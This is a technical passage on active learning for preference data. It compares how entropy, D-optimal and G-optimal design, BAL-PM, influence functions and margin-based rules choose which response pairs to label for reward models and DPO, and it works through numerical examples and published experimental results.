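Suppose the reward is linear, so that $r(x,y) = \theta^\top f(x,y)$, where $f(x,y)$ is a vector of features and $\theta$ holds their weights. Let $z$ be the first response's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$. Write $s = 1$ if it wins and $s = 0$ if it loses. The loss on the pair and its first two derivatives with respect to $\theta$ are

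$$\ell = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p), \qquad \nabla \ell = (p-s)\,z, \qquad \nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The label drops out of the second derivative because $s$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. Adding up the second derivatives over a set $S$ gives its Fisher information:

$$H(S) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

With many labels, the errors in the estimated weights have a covariance matrix of about $H^{-1}$, so more information means smaller errors.

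The outer product $zz^\top$ favors variety, because pairs whose responses differ in many ways add information about all the weights, while near-copies of the same pair keep adding it along one direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label, so it favors uncertain pairs and is largest when both responses are equally likely to be preferred.

The length of $z$ matters too. Labeling a pair of almost identical responses provides almost no information about $\theta$, because their $z$ is close to zero. Entropy still ranks the pair close to the top, because the model gives each response a nearly equal chance of being preferred.

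In a model with one feature, a larger difference between the responses also makes the winner easier to predict. The information is then proportional to $m^2 p(1-p)$, where $m$ is the margin. It rises from 0.0025 at a margin of 0.1 to 0.20 at a margin of 1, peaks at 0.44 at a margin of 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at a margin of 4. At the peak, the better response wins 92% of the time, so the most informative pair is some way from a tie. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, likewise advises comparing responses with moderate reward differences. With several features, two responses can differ greatly and still nearly tie, for instance if one is more accurate and the other better organized, so the pair does well on both factors.

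### D-optimal and G-optimal design

To compare sets, a developer has to reduce the matrix $H(S)$ to one number. D-optimal design uses the determinant and looks for the set that makes it largest. The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so a larger determinant leaves fewer plausible values. Adding one pair to a set with information $H$ changes the determinant to

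$$\det\!\big(H + p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1} z\big)$$

The quantity $z^\top H^{-1} z$ is the variance of the estimated margin. Like ActiveDPO's score, it is large for pairs unlike those already labelled. D-optimal design multiplies this variance by the variance of the label.

For example, take a model with three features and weights (0, 0, 4). Suppose the labels so far give a diagonal $H$ with entries 10, 1 and 1, so the first weight is the best known. Four candidate pairs then compare as follows:

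| Pair | $z$ | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $z^\top H^{-1}z$ | Rise in determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, familiar difference | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Tie, new difference | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| Clear winner, new difference | (0, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Tie, almost identical responses | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25% |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between the three ties, and a rule based only on new differences doesn't distinguish between the second and third pairs. Multiplying the two scores puts the second pair far ahead.

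A batch scored on its own can repeat information from earlier batches, so Shen and colleagues also test a past-aware version that adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant. This makes the rule similar to BALD. If the uncertainty about $\theta$ is Gaussian, any increase in $\log\det H$ lowers its entropy by half that amount, so the past-aware rule picks the batch expected to reduce that entropy most, without needing an ensemble.

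Another variant drops $p(1-p)$ and maximizes the determinant of $\sum z_i z_i^\top$. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, applies the idea to questions that each come with a list of possible answers. The variant ignores the model's predictions, so a developer can use it before buying any labels. It is a diversity criterion. With the identity matrix added to avoid zero determinants, it gives the same value as the determinantal score computed from inner products between the vectors $z_i$. ActiveDPO applies the same rule one pair at a time, using gradients instead of features.

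G-optimal design looks at predictions instead of weights. It minimizes the largest variance of any estimated margin in the pool:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{z \in D}\ z^\top H(S)^{-1} z$$

Like k-center, G-optimal design focuses on the worst case, so one unusual pair can determine the choice. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design because it doesn't require a list of the pairs to be predicted. In ordinary linear regression, the two designs are the same if labels can be split among the pairs in any proportion.

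Zhao and Jun's objection to judging pairs by the width of their confidence intervals applies to both designs. Including $p(1-p)$ doesn't answer the objection and can make the problem worse. In their example with one near-tie among many easy pairs, a label on the near-tie carries more information than a label on an easy pair, so a G-optimal rule needs about a fifth fewer labels to narrow the near-tie's interval to the same width. The rule therefore gives the near-tie fewer labels than any other pair, even though the near-tie needs the most labels to settle.

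### Using the last layer of a neural network

A neural reward model is nonlinear in its inputs, but its last layer is usually linear. This layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights and adds up the results. Shen and colleagues treat those outputs as the features $f(x,y)$ and apply the linear theory to the last layer alone.

Their reward model passes a language model's fixed embedding of the prompt and response through a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The Fisher information is therefore a 64-by-64 matrix, which a computer can handle almost instantly. Because the true $p$ is unknown, they substitute the current model's prediction (a plug-in estimate). They hold the features fixed while choosing a batch, then retrain the whole network on all the labels, which takes a few minutes with 10,000 labels.

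### Searching for the best subset

Because finding the exact D-optimal subset is NP-hard, Shen and colleagues approximate it by giving every candidate a weight of 1 and asking how fast the determinant would fall if each weight were reduced. For the logarithm of the determinant, the rate is

$$p(1-p)\,z^\top H(P)^{-1} z$$

where $H(P)$ is the information in the whole set of candidates $P$. They keep the pairs with the highest rates. This takes one pass, but it scores each pair against the full candidate set and not against the pairs selected so far.

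Suppose the candidates are all ties with $z$ of equal length, and they fall into three groups of exact copies, with one, three and nine pairs. Each group's $z$ is at right angles to the others'. The rates for pairs in these groups are 1, 1/3 and 1/9, respectively. Keeping the three pairs with the highest rates selects the single pair and two copies from the group of three. The largest group gets no labels, so the determinant is zero. Shen and colleagues also mention sampling pairs with probability proportional to these rates, which would give each group the same chance on the first draw.

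In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) instead build the set greedily. They update $H$ after each pair, so a copy of a selected pair immediately loses value. To save time, they consider only 256 randomly chosen remaining pairs at each step and refit the model only when the number of labels has doubled.

### Eight scoring rules on the same task

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules. Seven are D-optimal design, its past-aware version, the design-matrix determinant, entropy, the largest absolute margin, BatchBALD, and a coreset method, which selects a subset to reproduce training on the full data. The eighth is presumably random selection.

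They used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, with responses and embeddings from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, then used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 of the possible pairs. An existing reward model labelled the selected pairs. They tested the new reward model by measuring how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

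The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures. Over five repetitions, the other rules gave much more variable results than these two and sometimes had unstable training. The paper presents its results as learning curves and gives no percentage of labels saved, so it is clearer that the D-optimal rules did better than by how much. Doubling the width of the network or the number of prompts per round made little difference.

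Both D-optimal rules improved with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Frequent retraining keeps the features and the estimates of $p$ up to date, which would help a rule that depends on both. Shen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer approach is more stable than BatchBALD because it doesn't need a probability distribution over every parameter in the network. They also conjecture that the last-layer approach works because rewards are already close to linear in the embeddings of a good language model.

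When they allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, the D-optimal rules still did best, but entropy improved the most. The likely reason is the length of $z$. Two responses to the same prompt that nearly tie are often much alike, so $z$ is short and comparing them provides little information. Nearly tied responses to different prompts usually differ in many features, so $z$ is longer and entropy's choices are more informative.

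As in the ActiveDPO experiments, reward models both provided the labels and scored the results, so the ranking of the rules may be different with human labels.

### D-optimal design for DPO

Kveton and colleagues extend the method to DPO by assuming that the language model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalizing constant. The implicit reward margin then becomes $\beta(\theta^\top z - b)$, where $b$ is the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. Differentiating the DPO loss twice gives

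$$H(S) = \beta^2 \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

This is the earlier matrix multiplied by $\beta^2$, with $p$ now computed from the implicit margin.

The two proposed algorithms, ADPO and ADPO+, differ only in how they estimate $p$. ADPO selects pairs before labelling, so it estimates $p$ from the labels collected so far. ADPO+ prunes after labelling, so it can fit the estimate to every label in the pool before choosing a subset. The labels affect ADPO+ only through that estimate. The score does not otherwise depend on which response won, so a pair with a reversed label can rank as highly as one with a correct label.

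Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in any estimated margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels. They assume that each pair is labelled at most once, which is closer to practice than the repeated labels in most earlier proofs. This requires them to assume that the pool always contains enough varied pairs, and they don't derive how varied it is. The bound is also loose at the scale of a language model. With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, $d/\sqrt{n}$ is 64, but the theorem's limits on the features and weights already cap the error at 2 when $\beta$ is 1.

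Their first experiments match the theory. They turned image features from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets into 65,536 artificial comparisons and simulated the labels with a logistic model. One baseline was the practical version of APO, from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das et al., 2025). It selects the most uncertain pairs but leaves out $p(1-p)$. Kveton and colleagues call it D-optimal, and Zhao and Jun call it G-optimal. Both names fit because, without $p(1-p)$, the pair with the widest confidence interval also raises the determinant most.

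Comparing APO, ADPO and ADPO+ shows the effect of the factor $p(1-p)$. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 16,384 labels to match the largest margin error that APO reached with 32,768, and fewer than 8,192 to match random selection with 32,768. ADPO was second best on this measure, so the factor helped even when estimated from fewer labels, and a better estimate helped more. The errors are relative to the model that DPO would produce from the whole pool, so by this measure a selection rule can at best reproduce that model, even if some of the pool's labels are bad.

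The results with language models are less clear. Kveton and colleagues tested Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a preference dataset. ADPO+ gave the lowest loss and the largest average margin with both models, and ADPO was among the best three methods at larger budgets. Accuracy showed no clear trend. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the responses are similar in quality, so small changes in a model can reverse how it ranks them.

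The design of this experiment also limits how much the selection method could affect the results. The subsets held roughly 2,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs, so at the top of that range any two selections must share most of their pairs. The average margins stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6. At a margin of 0.6, $p(1-p)$ is 0.23, barely below its maximum of 0.25. The uncertainty factor was therefore almost constant for a typical pair, and D-optimal design was close to the variant that ignores predictions.

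### Adding prompt variety to BALD

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) introduces BAL-PM, which adds diversity without a linear model. An earlier attempt to choose preference pairs with BALD had done no better than random selection, and Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to the top-scoring pairs repeating one another.

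Their score has two terms:

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \gamma\,\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the BALD score, estimated with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second term estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the selected prompts, a measure of how widely they spread over the feature space. Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so it is large in sparse regions. $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within that neighbour's distance, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

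The BALD scores stay fixed while the algorithm fills a batch. After each selection, it only has to raise the count for nearby prompts, which lowers their combined scores. This takes much less computation than BatchBALD, which recalculates how much information the labels in a batch would share.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the human labels from TL;DR, using about 93,000 pairs for selection and training. With BAL-PM, the preference model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict held-out labels equally well. They also tested the same models on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the training data, and the reduction was 68%. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on TL;DR was still 31% to 33%. BALD alone did no better than random selection on TL;DR, but it helped on the news summaries.

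The prompt counts support their explanation. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, whereas nearly every BAL-PM batch had no repeated prompts until the supply of distinct prompts ran low. But the pool averaged between six and seven pairs for each of its roughly 14,000 distinct prompts. In a pool with one pair per prompt, such as binarized UltraFeedback, there would be no exact repeats to avoid, so the saving might be smaller.

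The entropy term also depends only on prompts, so it can't distinguish two pairs that share a prompt. It can favour meaningless prompts if they are scattered across the feature space, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

Two later papers raise doubts about BAL-PM, but neither tested it. Lin and colleagues criticize it for measuring uncertainty with something other than the language model being trained. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules and found that BatchBALD, the one most similar to BAL-PM, performed worse than D-optimal design.

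### What the combined rules inherit

Like coverage rules, the determinant rules depend on fixed features. If the features don't capture the number of electors, two election answers that differ only in that number look identical, so the predicted preference between them is a tie. Entropy would still select the pair for annotation, but D-optimal design would rank it near the bottom, so in this case the combined rule does worse than uncertainty alone.

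Like uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design needs a good estimate of $p$, which is hardest to get when there are few labels. If a developer starts by assuming that every pair is even, the first batch is the same as under the design-matrix rule. But a model then trained on a few hundred labels may be overconfident. If it predicts 98% for a pair that is really even, the estimate of the information in that pair will be too low by a factor of about thirteen. Zhao and Jun guard against this by starting their main algorithm with a batch chosen by G-optimal design without the factor $p(1-p)$. Their formula for the size of that batch requires a lower bound on $p(1-p)$ in the true model, which a developer wouldn't know.

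Criteria that combine uncertainty and diversity also don't measure whether a label will improve the final model. D-optimal design values halving the variance of a weight equally whether or not that weight affects anything users care about. The influence formula contains the inverse of the same matrix, up to scaling, but multiplies it by the validation gradient, which picks out the directions that matter for a chosen goal. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Melo and colleagues trained a language model on the preferences they had learned, and Kveton and colleagues report no win rates.

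Lin and colleagues graded the responses of trained language models and found that APO performed inconsistently across their settings. They attribute this to APO's assumption that rewards are linear. But they ran APO as designed, on its original responses, while the other methods received new responses from the latest model in every round. Some of the difference in performance may therefore come from APO's older responses rather than its selection rule.

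## What each criterion assumes: five pairs ranked by every rule

The differences between the criteria are easiest to see on a pool small enough to score by hand. This example has five candidate pairs and a budget of two. Two features, detail and accuracy, describe each response. The reward is linear in these features and the current weights are (1, 0), so the model rewards detail and has learned nothing about accuracy.

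In the table, $z$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The margin is the first entry of $z$, because the second entry has a weight of zero.

| Pair | $z$ | Margin | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.130 |
| B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.2475 | 0.993 |
| C | (0.1, 2.0) | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.2494 | 0.998 |
| D | (0.1, 1.9) | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.2494 | 0.998 |
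| E | (−1.5, 0.2) | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.1491 | 0.685 |

Pair A has one very detailed answer and one with little detail. The two answers in B are almost the same. In C and D, the answers are about equally detailed, but one is far more accurate. In E, the annotator chose the answer that was much less detailed but slightly more accurate. The model had given that answer only an 18% chance of being chosen.

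### Four rules that work before labelling

The next four scores do not depend on the sign of $z$, so a developer can compute them without knowing which response annotators will choose.

Ranking by entropy selects C and D, which are near-copies. B falls only 0.005 bits short of being selected, even though we would learn very little about either weight from labeling it. Ranking by largest absolute margin selects A and E, whose absolute margins are 4 and 1.5.

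The design-matrix determinant scores two pairs together. For $z_1 = (a,b)$ and $z_2 = (c,d)$, it simplifies to

$$\det\big(z_1z_1^\top + z_2z_2^\top\big) = (ad - bc)^2$$

For A and C, this is $(4 \times 2 - 0 \times 0.1)^2 = 64$. For C and E, it is $(0.1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 1.5)^2 = 9.12$. D-optimal design multiplies the result by $p(1-p)$ for each of the two pairs, so A and C score $64 \times 0.0177 \times 0.2494 = 0.282$, while C and E score $9.12 \times 0.2494 \times 0.1491 = 0.339$.

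| Selected pairs | Design-matrix determinant | D-optimal score |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 64.0 | 0.282 |
| A and D | 57.8 | 0.254 |
| C and E | 9.12 | 0.339 |
| D and E | 8.24 | 0.306 |
| A and E | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| C and D | 0.0001 | 0.000006 |

The other four combinations score below 0.2 on the first measure and below 0.01 on the second. The design-matrix determinant therefore selects A and C, D-optimal design selects C and E, and both rank entropy's choice last.

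Shen and colleagues saw similar patterns in a larger two-dimensional simulation, in which each rule chose 200 comparisons per round. The entropy rule compared points with nearly equal rewards, and the largest-margin rule compared extreme points with many others. The design-matrix rule and D-optimal design both spread their comparisons widely. D-optimal design used many anchor points and often compared several other points with a single anchor.

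D-optimal design selects E over A because the model's prediction for A is nearly certain. If the model is overconfident and the weight on detail should be 0.5 instead of 1, A's margin is 2 and its $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.018 to 0.105. With this weight, A and C together score 1.68 and C and E together score 0.50, so an error in one weight is enough to reverse the choice.

### Influence, with two validation sets

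Computing influence requires the labels. With $\beta$ set to 1 and the identity in place of the Hessian, a pair's score is $\sigma(-m)$ times the dot product of $z$ with the validation direction. This is the average direction in which the validation pairs push the weights. Suppose first that this direction is (0.3, 0), so the validation pairs push the weight on detail up and leave the weight on accuracy unchanged. B then scores $0.450 \times 0.06 = 0.027$ and A scores $0.018 \times 1.2 = 0.022$.

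| Pair | $\sigma(-m)$ | Score with direction (0.3, 0) | Score with direction (0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| D | 0.475 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| E | 0.818 | −0.368 | −0.352 |

The rule picks B and A, a combination no other rule chose. With the direction (0.3, 0.1), it picks C and D instead, because $z$ for both pairs points almost entirely towards accuracy. Both picks have changed once the second component passes about 0.015, a twentieth of the first. A validation set with slightly more pairs about accuracy could therefore change both picks.

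Truncated influence would give yet another selection. With the first direction, dropping one pair from each end of the ranking removes E and B and leaves A, C and D.

Before labelling, first-order influence can't rank the pairs at all. Write $v$ for the validation direction. If the first response wins, the score is $(1-p)\,v^\top z$, and if it loses, the score is $-p\,v^\top z$. Weighting these by the model's own probabilities gives

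$$p(1-p)\,v^\top z - (1-p)\,p\,v^\top z = 0$$

for every pair. If the model's probabilities are right, no pair is expected to move the weights one way more than the other. The score becomes informative only when the label arrives.

### What happens when C and D go in together

With the direction (0.3, 0.1), the influence criterion picks C and D by adding up their separate scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) criticizes this way of estimating a group's effect because it ignores interactions between examples.

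To measure the error in this example, suppose the validation loss is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta - (1.3,\,0.1)\rVert^2$, which gives the direction (0.3, 0.1) at the current weights, and training on a pair moves the weights by $0.1\,\sigma(-m)\,z$. The loss starts at 0.0500, and training on C lowers it to 0.0436. According to first-order influence, adding D should lower it further to 0.0286, but it rises to 0.0458. It rises because C alone moves the accuracy weight from 0 to 0.095, close to its best value of 0.1, and D then moves it to 0.185. Training on C and B gives a loss of 0.0410, the lowest for any two pairs.

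A correction for this comes from Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They keep the second-order term when they expand the validation loss, so that the score includes an interaction between each two selected examples. Let $u_i = \sigma(-m_i)\,z_i$, let $u_S$ be the sum over the pairs already selected, and let $\eta$ be the step size. In the example, adding pair $i$ changes the validation loss by

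$$\Delta(i \mid S) = -\eta\,v^\top u_i + \eta^2\,u_S^\top u_i + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,u_i^\top u_i$$

The first term is ordinary influence. The middle term is large and positive when the new pair pushes the weights in the same direction as the selected ones. Once C is in the set, the terms for D are −0.0105, 0.0086 and 0.0041, which sum to a rise of 0.0022. For B they are −0.0032, 0.0005 and 0.0001, which sum to a fall of 0.0026. The correction matters less when training moves the weights less. At any step size below 0.06, D is again the better second choice, because C no longer brings the accuracy weight close enough to its best value.

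Heo and colleagues tested this correction as a greedy rule for choosing instruction-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model. These data consist of single responses. The rule did better than earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks, and ordinary influence did worse than random selection in the same setting.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) points out that greedy selection can miss the best set of two because it always includes the best single example, which the best set may not contain. In this example, greedy selection finds the best two, but ranking by individual scores misses B, an effect the paper calls masking.

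### Pair E: a bad label or a useful correction

E has the largest influence score by far, about fourteen times the size of B's, so keeping or dropping it matters more than any other choice in this pool. D-optimal design would select E for labeling, and the influence criterion would then delete the pair.

Reversing E's label raises its score under the direction (0.3, 0) from −0.368 to 0.082, the highest in the pool. Reversing the validation direction instead of the label raises the score to 0.368. The score therefore measures disagreement between E's label and the validation labels, but we can't tell from it which is wrong.

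The probability that E's label is an error depends on what one believes about the model's weights. Suppose annotators record the wrong choice by mistake on 10% of pairs. If the weights (1, 0) are right, there is a 16.4% chance that an annotator genuinely prefers E's chosen response and records that correctly, and an 8.2% chance that the annotator prefers the other response and records this label by mistake. The chance that the label is a mistake is therefore one in three. If the weight on detail should be −1, because readers find long answers tiresome, those figures become 73.6% and 1.8%, and the chance of a mistake falls to 2%.

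More labels could settle the question, because a second independent annotator, allowing for slips, would choose the same response 25% of the time under the first set of weights and 75% under the second. A's label is also useful evidence, since it is about eight times as likely under the first set as under the second. But entropy ranks A last and D-optimal design leaves it out, because both calculate A's value from the prediction that is in doubt.

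An annotator may also have different priorities. E's label matches the priorities of anyone who gives accuracy more than 7.5 times the weight of detail. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on preference training for image generators, argues that unusual labels can be mistakes or can reflect a minority's view, and that "correct" is sometimes hard to define. Min and colleagues simulated differences in priorities using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their simulated expert weighted correctness at 1.04 and verbosity at −0.33, so a label that favours the less detailed response may be the expert's. A second simulated annotator used other weights. Min and colleagues used influence scores, computed against 432 expert-labelled pairs, to help adjust those weights, which raised the annotator's agreement with the expert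 by 15.8%.

The evidence on how often such pairs are errors is mixed. *LiLAW* (2025) examined the 25 training images on which an image classifier disagreed most strongly with the recorded label, and all 25 labels were wrong. But a photograph usually has one right label, whereas two answers to a prompt may both have merit. Among the preference pairs that Min and colleagues flagged as most harmful, their human reviewers found that just under half were mislabelled.

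Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested the mislabelling explanation by reversing labels. They measured each pair's loss under models that had not trained on it, ranked about 7,000 pairs by this loss and reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Training on the hard pairs still harmed the model, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. The test can't rule out a large minority of errors, though, because reversing the whole group also spoils its correct labels. Gao, Li and colleagues propose instead that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Across three model sizes, the best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest pairs, rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. If they are right, E could be correctly labelled, harmful to a small model and useful to a larger one.

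Another advantage of rechecking E's label instead of deleting the pair is that, if the label is wrong, the pair can still be used with the label reversed.

### The assumptions side by side

The table includes the interaction correction as a separate rule, since it changes both what influence assumes and what it costs.

| Criterion | Needs | Assumes | Fails when | Accounts for redundancy? | Cost |
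|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Calibrated predictions | Unpredictable labels teach the most | Readers genuinely disagree, or the model is confidently wrong | No | One forward pass per response |
| Largest absolute margin | Reward estimates | Confident predictions are often wrong | The model is usually right about large margins | No | One forward pass per response |
| Design-matrix determinant | Features | The features capture what matters, and all labels are equally noisy | Large differences have obvious winners, as in A | Yes | One forward pass per response, plus matrix updates |
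| D-optimal design | Features and calibrated predictions | The features capture what matters, and the current weights are roughly right | The model is overconfident | Yes | As above, plus a reward estimate |
| First-order influence | Labels, a validation set and gradients | The validation set represents the goal, and effects add up | Validation labels are biased, or many top pairs push the same way | No, with the identity for the Hessian | One gradient per training and validation pair; hours for 5,000 pairs in the exact version Zhang and colleagues ran |
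| Influence with interactions | The same, plus the curvature of the validation loss | The validation set represents the goal, and a second-order approximation is accurate | Validation labels are biased, or training moves the weights far | Yes | As above, plus curvature estimates and repeated scoring of the pool |

The labels in the fifth and sixth rows are the candidate pairs' own labels. The first, second and fourth rules also depend on labels, but only on the labels used to train the current model.

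Even the "yes" entries depend on the features, which may miss a difference that matters, as with the election pair. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* identifies this problem as possibly the main weakness of its information measures, which all assume that one of the models under consideration is correct. Here, that assumption would mean that some choice of two weights describes readers' preferences.

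The standard derivation of influence functions also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, as Min and colleagues note. This means that the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. A linear reward model with a small penalty on its weights meets this condition, but a deep network such as a language model doesn't.

The scores also don't account for a change of training method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains on easy pairs with DPO and has the model imitate only the chosen response in difficult ones. The rejected response in a difficult pair is therefore not used in the loss, so a score based on the difference between the two responses no longer describes the update.

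### Why the goal has to come first

Each rule is right for a different goal. Entropy finds the labels the model is least able to predict. The two determinants find the set that makes the weights most precise, but one assumes equal noise in every label and the other uses the model's predictions. First-order influence finds the labelled pairs that most reduce a particular validation loss for a small step. The largest-margin rule is harder to justify in these terms, but Shen and colleagues note that similar rules are useful for finding good examples rather than drawing an accurate boundary between good and bad ones.

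Changing the goal can change which pairs are best to label, even when the model and the information matrix stay the same. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1, and the responses the reward model will compare differ only in detail, so the accuracy weight is irrelevant. Labeling C and E, the D-optimal choice, would reduce the variance of the detail weight to 0.75, while labeling A and E would reduce it to 0.62, so A and E are now the best two pairs. They also have the largest absolute margins, but they are chosen here because they carry the most information about detail.

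Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make the same objection to BALD, which measures information about a model's parameters. They construct a problem in which the BALD score of a set of observations grows without limit while the information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero, because the observations are too far from the region where predictions are needed. In their experiments, enlarging the pool made BALD's choices worse, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs for it to select.

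Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain, measures how much a candidate's label should reveal about the label of a randomly drawn target input:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\,I(y;\,y_* \mid x,\,x_*)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $x_*$ is the target, and $y$ and $y_*$ are their labels. For preference data, the targets would be pairs like those the reward model will judge. The targets need no labels, so a developer could use this score earlier than influence, but would still have to decide which targets to draw.

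That decision depends on how the model will be used, not on the mathematics of information. Mukherjee and colleagues want to rank every list of answers correctly, so they minimize the largest prediction error over all the lists. A developer who only needs the best answer to common prompts would accept large errors elsewhere.

Even when the goal is fixed, the formula that best estimates it may not select the best data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) compares BALD with predictive entropy as estimates of how much a model's predictive uncertainty will eventually fall. BALD tended to be the worse estimate in the cases studied, but it selected better training data.

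## Are closely matched pairs informative or noisy?

Two methods rank the pairs in UltraFeedback by nearly the same score but keep opposite ends of the ranking. Gao and colleagues train models on half the data, measure the DPO loss of each pair in the other half, and keep the pairs with the lowest loss. The loss falls as the signed implicit reward margin rises, so these are the pairs with the largest margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, by Qi, Xu and Jin, keeps the pairs with the smallest margins. Both papers report that a language model trained with DPO on the selected pairs matched or beat one trained on the whole dataset.

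A small margin can come from epistemic uncertainty, in which case the pair is worth training on, or from aleatoric uncertainty, in which case its label is nearly random.

### Why small margins could teach more

Qi, Xu and Jin start from the gradient of the DPO loss. For a pair with implicit margin $m$, its length is

$$\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert = \sigma(-m)\,\lVert \nabla m \rVert$$

Among pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label, near-ties have the largest weight $\sigma(-m)$ and the highest entropy.

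The argument has three gaps. First, the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. Qi, Xu and Jin set negative margins aside as a sign of reversed preferences, but their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects the negative ones first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, a 10% selection contains only pairs with negative margins, and includes near-ties only if some of those margins are close to zero. Second, the factor $\lVert \nabla m \rVert$ also matters, and it is small when the two responses are almost identical. Third, the margins come from a separate model that has already had preference training. The model about to be trained starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so it initially gives them all the same weight.

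The experiments are more encouraging than the argument. Qi, Xu and Jin scored four datasets with an aligned Llama-3 model, kept 10% of each, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers:

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
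| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Selecting pairs with small margins beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.4 points, so the agreement across four datasets is better evidence than any one gap. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is less fair because they kept 50% of UltraFeedback rather than 10%.

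Qi, Xu and Jin also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. On Skywork, accuracy was 75.9% with the smallest-margin pairs, 71.9% with randomly selected pairs and 78.1% with all the data. The smallest-margin pairs gave higher accuracy than random pairs on all four datasets, but lower accuracy than the full data on three of them.

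Narrowing the selection from the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins to the lowest 5% reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8% on SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences. The smaller selection still contains about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the drop. The pairs with the very lowest margins could include many wrong labels.

An earlier result favours small margins when pairs are selected before labelling. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B some initial preference training, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. In one test, they used the absolute implicit margin to pick one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In another, they took an arbitrary pair for each prompt and used the margins to choose among prompts. The reward model PairRM supplied the labels.

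Selecting pairs with small margins worked better than random selection in both tests, and selecting pairs with large margins worked worse. When Yang and colleagues added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000, the trained model got worse. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, selecting pairs with small margins kept improving the model, while random selection eventually made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that Muldrew and colleagues favoured large margins because they started from a base model and had very few labels.

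PairRM applies the same standard to every pair, so its labels contain none of the annotator disagreement that makes near-ties noisy. PairRM also graded the trained models, though GPT-4 served as a second judge.
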